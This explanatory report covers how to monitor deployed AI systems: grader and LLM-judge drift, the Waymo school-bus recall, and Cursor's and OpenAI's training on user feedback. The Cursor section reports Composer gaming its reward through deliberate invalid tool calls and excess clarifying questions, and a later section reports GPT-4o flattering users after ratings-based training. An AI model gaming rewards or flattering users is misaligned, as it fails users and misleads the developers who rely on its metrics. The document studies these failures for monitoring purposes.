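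Suppose grader A scores every interview in spring and gives an average of 80 points. By summer the agent has improved by five points on any grader's scale. But grader B, who gives ten points fewer than A for the same interview, now scores 80% of the interviews.

| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from A | 80 | 85 |
| Average score from B | none | 75 |
| Share graded by B | 0% | 80% |
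| Overall average | 80 | 77 |

The agent has improved by five points, but its average score has dropped by three. To find out why, the company has both reviewers grade 20 of the spring recordings in summer. Reviewer A gives them an average of 80 and reviewer B gives them 70. Both graded the same recordings, so the ten-point gap must come from the graders. B did 80% of the summer grading, which lowered the summer average by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Adding those points back gives a corrected summer average of 85.

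The fixed set can also reveal when both graders have changed in the same way. If A now gave the old recordings 84 and B gave them 74, the gap would still be ten points, but both graders would have become four points more generous since spring. The agent would have improved by only one point. The reviewers should not know which recordings belong to the set, since they might grade those more carefully.

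### The improvement that the average hid

In the real data, B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on the stability index. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. B graded 43% of the August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. After adjusting for this, the agent had improved by 0.48 (the 0.01 discrepancy is due to rounding). Over the whole period, the raw trend was practically zero, while the adjusted index rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.12 a month.

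No single correction for B would work for every measure. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and the two agreed on freezes. Reviewers can more easily disagree about how long a pause is too long than about whether the picture froze. B was more lenient than A on critical failures, with a flagging rate 2.2 percentage points lower in the same batches.

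The rate of critical failures followed a different trend from the index. After adjustment and smoothing, it rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Some of these failures may have been recording faults, because a candidate who reconnected could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

The study had no fixed set of recordings. A and B graded different interviews from the same batch, so the adjustment assumes that neither received harder ones. It also assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant, but the gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the agent would appear to have improved. The mix of applicants also changed, with referrals supplying 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44%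 for those posted in August.

### Changes between recorded releases

The company released three updates that affected the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest lasting shift in the adjusted index came around 1 June, seven weeks after the April release. Someone may have changed a setting outside the main code, the supplier may have updated a model without changing its name, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

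The change of reviewers could also account for part of the jump. On 1 June, B was only 0.53 standard deviations stricter than A, but the adjustment assumes 0.79. Since B graded half of that batch, the batch's adjusted score is about 0.13 higher than A's grades alone would give. This makes the size of the June jump less certain, but it doesn't affect the rise over several months, which also appears in A's grades.

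Zhang and Esposito use the movement between releases to estimate how soon an evaluation goes out of date. They put its standard deviation at 0.086 a week. Their forecasts imply an uncertainty of about 0.05 just after the last batch, so after h weeks it is

√(0.05² + 0.086² × h)

After five weeks this reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, the largest of the three. From then on, the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. The five-week estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. It also assumes the movement was gradual, but the researchers detected no drift in the index when they set aside the late-May jump as well as the releases.

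### What support tickets added

Support tickets provided evidence that did not depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio of interview tickets to interviews fell by 7% a month. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the numbers of technical tickets and interviews grew.

This agrees with the adjusted index, but only in direction. Two series that both move steadily in the same direction for months will agree even if they are unrelated. Many people who have a bad interview never complain, and newer applicants may have differed from earlier ones in how willing they were to complain. The ticket records also began on 4 May, too late to confirm the spring rise in critical failures.

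Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the grading programme caused the improvement. The company evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no unevaluated period or group for comparison. The change log contains no references to reviewers' findings, and code changes were no more common in the week after a batch of grades than expected by chance. But that test was weak, detecting the link in only 37% of simulations where every change followed a finding. To measure the effect, a company would have to record which finding led to each change and deliberately vary how much it evaluates over time.

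They instead calculate what share of the reduction in interview tickets the programme must have caused to pay for itself. Reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and September had 428 fewer interview tickets than if the May ratio of interview to technical tickets had continued. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme breaks even if it caused 18% of that reduction. The average monthly reduction from June to September was much smaller, so the required share would be higher.

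The reviewers caught one problem that the checklist did not cover. In a version under test before release, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the stability index stayed almost flat. One reviewer did nearly all of this grading, so a change of grader probably did not cause the drop. A grader that filled in only the checklist would have missed whatever the reviewer disliked.

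### When the grader is a model

Many companies now use language models as graders because people can't keep up with the volume. Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, validated its model judges against clinicians' annotations and now uses them to score thousands of notes a day.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, describe three ways such a judge can change: its developer updates the underlying model, someone revises the rubric (the written grading criteria), or the team recalibrates the judge on new labels from clinicians. Any of these can change the scores even when the notes are no better or worse.

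Replacing the judge model can change scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, although both models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.53 and 0.51). Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a team that monitored only correlation would have missed the change. Rewording the judge's instruction can also change its results. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which this raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

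As in the example with A and B, re-scoring a fixed set of cases detects such changes because the cases and their human labels stay the same. Any change in scores beyond random variation must therefore come from the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays would have detected each of four model upgrades at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth upgrade, which moved scores by only 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

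Subtracting the average difference repairs the scores only if the new judge ranks cases in much the same order as the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three models as judges of research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no correction could recover a ranking among them, and 59% of the top 30% changed from the previous version. The measured difference also depends on which fixed cases are used. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set but only 0.11 stricter on a wider pool. A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain between successive releases of MiniMax M2.

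### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs two sequential tests in parallel, both based on the kind of bet described earlier. One checks for falling scores on live cases, and the other checks for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and human labels on a fixed set of cases. If only the live test raises an alarm, the method attributes it to the system. If the fixed-set test raises an alarm before the live test does, or within a specified number of cases afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

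Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with the change introduced after the first 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 fixed cases for every five live ones. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 live cases. With only 50 fixed cases and one re-scored for every 20 live ones, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

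A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the live scores, which could be mistaken for a decline in the system. The method attributed 110 of 120 such changes correctly when it waited up to 300 cases for the second alarm. Half of those runs also contained a real decline in the system, but the method does not identify both causes. It attributes the change to the judge, and the team has to re-establish the judge's baseline before it can trust the live scores again.

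### Why fixed cases are not enough

A judge can also become less reliable without changing. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions, the judge may pass the note.

Adding a criterion may not solve the problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs, judges scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, and guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each against the note helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of notes with omissions.

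Suppose a judge flags 80% of notes with invented content, 10% of notes with omissions and no good notes. An update to the scribe then makes invented content rarer and omissions more common.

| Per 1,000 notes | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with invented content | 40 | 20 |
| Notes with an omission | 10 | 60 |
| Faulty notes the judge flags | 33 | 22 |
| Faulty notes the judge passes | 17 | 58 |

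The number of faulty notes has risen from 50 to 80, but the judge flags a third fewer notes, so the scribe appears to have improved. Re-scoring old notes reveals nothing, because the same judge gives them the same scores. The team could add omissions to the fixed set, but only after learning that omissions were a problem.

Clinicians can discover this by reading a random sample of recent notes that the judge passed. The share of these notes with errors rises from 1.8% to 5.9%, and detecting that rise takes about 330 notes from each period, by the formula for case counts. The clinicians should not see the judge's verdict first, because it could sway them. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Clinicians also differ in how strictly they grade, so they need some cases in common, as A and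 B did.

If clinicians start to disagree with the judge more often on recent notes, the judge's scores on the fixed set can help the team find the cause. A change in those scores suggests that the judge has changed, and the team can then restore or recalibrate it. If the scores stay the same, the notes or the clinicians' standards have probably changed.

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call it judge drift when an unchanged judge agrees less with people as the cases change. They found that rewriting the judge's prompt using recent human scores could restore the agreement, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. Their experiments supplied a human score for every case immediately. A hospital would have to pay clinicians for those scores and wait for them, although the correction described earlier can somewhat reduce how many scores it needs to track an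 average.

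## Waymo and school buses: monitoring one driving situation

A random sample of interviews can show whether an AI interviewer is improving on average, but it will rarely include a failure that occurs only in one uncommon situation. Driverless cars encounter many uncommon situations. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and in 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait while the bus's red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side, is out.

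Two federal agencies investigated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot regulate.

### Cars that tried to get out of the way

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

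With the repair Waymo released on 5 November, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release made other changes to how the cars behave around buses, so if violations later fell, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the fault |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
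| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB announces its investigation |
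| 6 November | NHTSA starts to examine whether the fix was adequate |

### Who noticed first

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars passing the buses before anyone is known to have recognised the problem. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district has videos going back to the first week of classes in August. Bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district searched its footage for Waymo cars only after hearing of an incident in Atlanta.

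That incident happened on 22 September, and a local television station broadcast a video of it. The car stopped for the bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. The broadcast prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

In its filing, Waymo says its own "field monitoring" found an event that also took place on 22 September and may be the same one. It describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back, but does not explain what field monitoring covers or when it detected the event. Engineers identified the fault in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The filing does not give the day, so it is unclear whether they did so before NHTSA opened its investigation. The public evidence therefore does not establish who first recognised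 the pattern, although it does show what first recorded the violations.

Each method of detection has gaps. Bus cameras cover only the districts that have them, and Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's cars have probably passed stopped buses elsewhere without being counted. In Austin, a contractor receives the footage automatically and district police decide what counts as a violation. Waymo's logs cover every car, but an automatic search of them may depend on what the car recognised. If the software failed to recognise an extended stop arm, a search for cars that passed one would miss the event.

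Comparing the two sources gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose the logs for Austin show 40 violations and the cameras show 20, of which 16 appear in both. The logs include 16 of the cameras' 20 violations, or 80%. If they include 80% of all violations, the total is about 50, and both sources missed about 6. The true total is probably higher, because some violations, such as those in clear daylight, are easier for both methods to detect.

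### What a driving trace records

In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation and ending at least 30 seconds after it. It also requested the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speeds, all synchronised with the video. NHTSA asked about the software version, the location and any help from remote staff as well. Answering these questions requires a trace with several layers of data.

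| Layer | What it contains | What it can show about a stopped bus |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera images and distance measurements | Whether the stop arm was visible |
| Reading of the scene | The objects and signals that the software identified | Whether it recognised the bus and its signals |
| Predictions | The expected movements of other road users | Whether it expected the bus to pull out |
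| Planned path | Where the car intended to go, and when | When it decided to move |
| Remote assistance | Questions to staff and their answers | Whether a person gave it wrong information |

Without these layers, different faults can look the same. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that, according to Waymo, the bus in the Atlanta incident was blocking a driveway the Waymo car was leaving, and its lights and stop sign were not visible. The sensor data could confirm or refute that. The fault in the August release was instead in how the software used its predictions.

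On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent answered its query incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

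A record of only the car's position and speed would show it stopping and then driving on, as in the autumn. But the November fix dealt with how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, and did not address wrong answers from staff. The January violation shows that cars were still passing buses, but not that the original fault had returned.

### Replaying an event with new software

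Waymo's filing reports "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe the tests. Engineers can test such a fix by replaying recorded events. They first run the old software on the stored sensor data to check that it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the replay has left out something that contributed to the mistake. They then run the new software on the same data and compare its planned path with the original one.

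This works only until the two versions act differently. Suppose the old software waited four seconds and then drove on, while the new software keeps waiting. After four seconds, the recorded images come from a car driving past the bus, but the new software needs images from a car that is still stopped.

Engineers then need a simulator, which rebuilds the scene from the trace, moves the car as the new software directs and calculates what its sensors would detect. The other road users can repeat their recorded movements, but some of them may have been reacting to the car. On 12 January, a vehicle behind the Waymo followed it past the bus. If the Waymo remains stopped in the simulation, the simulator has to predict what that driver would do.

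The January event also shows what a software replay can miss. If the replay includes the remote agent's recorded "No", the new software may pass the bus again for the same reason. Waymo could test the remote agents' answers by showing the stored images to other agents and measuring how often they answer wrongly.

A good set of replays also includes events in which the car should move, such as an ambulance approaching from behind, because a car that never moved would pass every school-bus test. Engineers can create more cases by changing the timing of the lights or the position of the bus, but these variants still resemble the original events, however many there are.

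### Whether the fix worked

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo declined.

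The letter said that the updates were clearly not working. However, Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November, and NewsNation dates the latest violation in the district's count to 14 November. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The software version in each trace would show which ones were.

The recalled fault can't explain all the earlier violations either. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the district's videos begin in August, before the faulty release was in wide use. Even repairing that fault perfectly might not have stopped every violation.

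By mid-January, Austin's count had risen to 24, according to School Transportation News. If all five additional violations happened after 17 November, the rate had fallen from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. Had the underlying rate stayed the same, the chance of so few of the 24 falling after that date would have been about 4%. But buses don't run in the holidays. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the later rate was 0.9 per school week and the chance rises to about 25%. The counts are too small to show whether the fix reduced violations, but they show that it didn't end them. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another violation on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

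On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Violations could have become less frequent even if most of the incidents came after the fix. Suppose NHTSA counted 40 incidents in 13 school weeks before the fix and 60 in 26 school weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter. If the cars also met twice as many buses each week in the later period, the rate per encounter would have fallen by more than 60%. But if the first 40 incidents were spread over 52 school weeks, the weekly rate would have tripled. NHTSA had asked for incidents from the previous three years, so the earlier period could have been long.

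Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency withheld the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true if most of the later violations happened between November and March, or if later ones did not lead to citations.

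### Good crash figures and a dangerous habit

In the statement announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to The Robot Report. Even if accurate, that figure does not count the school bus violations Waymo attributed to the fault, because none of them caused a collision.

Waymo's cars also spend very little of their driving time near stopped school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that they drove about two million miles a week, which would take 100,000 hours at an average of 20 mph. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week and waited a minute at each, those encounters would take 50 hours, or 0.05% of driving time. The misrouted Claude requests of August 2025 were also a small share of traffic at first, but more than 0.05%.

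A serious risk can also take years to produce a crash. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would lead to one injury in about 667 school weeks, or 18 years. Counting violations gives an earlier warning if someone checks each situation separately. Waymo's later recalls concerned other uncommon situations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might enter flooded roads, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers a fault affecting up to 3,871 vehicles.

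Once somebody finds such a fault, a fleet should be easier to correct than human drivers. District police officer Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". However, a ticket teaches only one human driver, while a ticket to a Waymo could be evidence of a fault in every car with the same software, which one update could repair.

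### How many clean encounters are enough

The formula for case counts in the first section cannot handle a period with no failures at all. A simpler calculation gives the highest violation rate that is still consistent with a clean record. If the true rate is p and encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

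(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 encounters with school buses without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters if there are no violations, and more if there are any.

| Violations observed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
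|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

An encounter counts as clean only if the monitor would have noticed a violation. If the monitor catches only half of violations, the limit after a clean record doubles to 6/n. The same calculation applies to replays. If the new software handled all 12 cited events correctly, and those events were a random sample of difficult encounters, its failure rate in such encounters could still be as high as 22%.

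The rule also works with weeks instead of encounters. At 1.5 violations a week, there would be only a 5% chance of two school weeks passing without a violation by luck. At the later rate of 0.9, it would take just over three weeks without a violation to reach the same 5%. Waymo's claim of no citations since March covers far more school weeks than that, even excluding the summer. If Austin's cameras and police continued to work as before, the claim is good evidence that violations there became rarer after March. It is much weaker evidence about cities where nobody films the buses.

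### The number that nobody published

Whether 1.5 violations a week is a high rate depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle, with answers due by 20 January 2026, but neither appears to have published it. The closest public figure comes from Waymo, which said its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Insurance Journal, 2026). That figure is not broken down for Austin and may include buses that had not stopped.

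Waymo's cars passed one in 67 of the stopped school buses they met in Austin if they met 100 a week, or one in 667 if they met 1,000 a week.

The lack of a denominator also makes it impossible to check Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's claim that the November update had made its cars better than people in this situation. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin by all drivers. That would be about 2,500 over the 13 or so weeks covered by the district's letter, and Waymo's 19 are 0.8% of them. Before the update, its cars were therefore better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. A comparison after the update would need the same share for that later period.

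Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so the company could quickly collect 3,000 encounters without a violation. But at 3,000 encounters a week, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 still means three violations a week. Showing that the whole fleet illegally passes fewer than one bus per school year would take three school years without a violation. Waymo would probably change the software many times in that time, and encounters from before a change count towards the total only if the change did not affect how the cars behave around buses.

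## Cursor and ChatGPT: turning records of use into model updates

Waymo's engineers had to identify a fault before they could change the software, but companies that run language models can sometimes skip that step by training the model on records of use. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has updated models this way several times a day. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' ratings to train an update in April 2025, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

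### Four routes from a record to a correction

| Route | Typical time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the code or the standing instructions | Hours to weeks | The repair exposes another fault or has too little effect |
| Add the failure to a test set | As soon as someone defines a good answer | The test catches only similar failures |
| Retrain on corrected cases | Weeks to months | The model loses abilities it had before |
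| Reinforcement learning from users' reactions | Hours at Cursor | The model earns rewards without doing the job |

New instructions can take effect the same day, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that they change a model's answers less than further training does. Adding a test case can stop a later version with the same failure from reaching users, but it doesn't correct the failure. Cursor built its Cursor Bench test set from its own engineers' and researchers' requests, with hand-curated solutions. If developers also train on such cases, they need new ones for testing, because the model may have memorised the answers.

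Retraining on corrected cases requires someone to supply the right answers, and too much of it can cause the forgetting seen in the Toronto study. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, a number that should be higher for better outputs. Developers can get this number quickly from users' reactions, but those reactions don't always measure what the developers want.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

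Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they train the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

Bad suggestions distract programmers, so the reward has to discourage guessing. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

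0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only if p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

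The training method, called policy gradient, lets the model vary its outputs at random, then makes those with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. In symbols,

∇J = E[R ∇log π(a|s)]

where J is the average reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the model produces output a in situation s, and R is the reward for that output. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's weights, and E is an average over outputs from the current model. Once Cursor updates the weights, the old suggestions come from a different model. It therefore has to release the new version to collect suitable data. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

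The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The improvement was therefore almost entirely that users were distracted by fewer unwanted suggestions. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the code worked.

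### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, reads files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments, but a person is harder to simulate than a computer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described additional training on live use:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
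2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test sets, including CursorBench, to check for significant losses.
5. If it finds none, it releases the version to people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a live comparison (an A/B test), training Composer 1.5 this way raised the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. The post doesn't include sample sizes or margins of error. The rate of kept edits could also rise if the model avoided difficult edits.

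Tests before each release can miss very small losses, which add up. If every release lowered the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, releasing every five hours would lower it by more than three points in a week. A team can detect this by also comparing new versions with one from a week or a month earlier.

### How Composer exploited its reward

Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples earned neither a reward nor a penalty. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

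Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. With a 30% chance of success, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call, which earns 0, scores higher. Tab's reward deliberately uses 0 in a similar way to discourage poor suggestions, but Composer's users wanted the task done. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many. Tracking only the reward would have shown an improvement, but Cursor noticed the problem because it monitored how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

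Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit serves as a bug report. This works if users notice the problem and react badly to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, then compared versions on at least a million live prompts each. A moderately trained version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original. A more strongly trained version received 28% more, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

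*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its researchers found that people usually give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. People also often rate a concrete answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a reward based on ratings can discourage questions, the opposite of what happened with Composer. The researchers therefore stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

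### How ratings entered the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. To update it, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

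Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

In a hypothetical example, the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

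| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on ratings, the candid answer stays ahead after either change alone, but the flattering answer moves ahead when both are made. Developers therefore have to test the combined update for sycophancy.

### Good test results and doubtful experts

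OpenAI tested the combined update, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to return each day, but neither approval nor daily use distinguishes useful answers from flattering ones.

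Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from trial users, and later called this the wrong decision.

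The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

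This was much faster than Anthropic's repairs in 2025, probably because the fault was easy to see and affected ordinary conversations across the service. But a rollback can restore a version that is still unacceptable, and the one OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

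OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up can record that someone enjoyed praise for a business plan, but not that they regretted following the plan a year later.

### Who gives feedback, and who stays

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose a company compares a candid version of a model with a flattering one. Users who rate an answer give it a thumbs-up if it was helpful and a thumbs-down if it wasn't, but flattery makes them more willing to give a thumbs-up and less willing to give a thumbs-down.

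| Per 10,000 answers | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Unhelpful answers | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 140 (2% of helpful answers) | 240 (4%) |
| Thumbs-down | 120 (4% of unhelpful answers) | 80 (2%) |
| Positive share of ratings | 54% | 75% |

The flattering version helps fewer people but scores 21 points higher in user ratings. Collecting ten times as many ratings would not change the percentages. The company could instead have experts grade a random sample of all answers, rated or not. By the formula for case counts, detecting the true difference between 70% and 60% would take about 350 answers from each version.

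An update can also change who supplies the next data. Suppose all 1,000 users rate every answer. Half want criticism and half want encouragement.

| Positive ratings | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 users who want criticism | 80% | 40% |
| 500 users who want encouragement | 60% | 90% |
| All 1,000 users | 70% | 65% |
| After 250 users who want criticism leave | 67% | 73% |

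Before release, the candid version wins by five points. If the company releases the flattering version anyway and half the users who want criticism leave, the flattering version wins the next comparison by about seven points, even though nobody has changed their opinion. Training on the new ratings would make the model even more flattering and could drive away more of those users. To detect this, the company could keep a random group of users on the candid version and count departures in each version's results.

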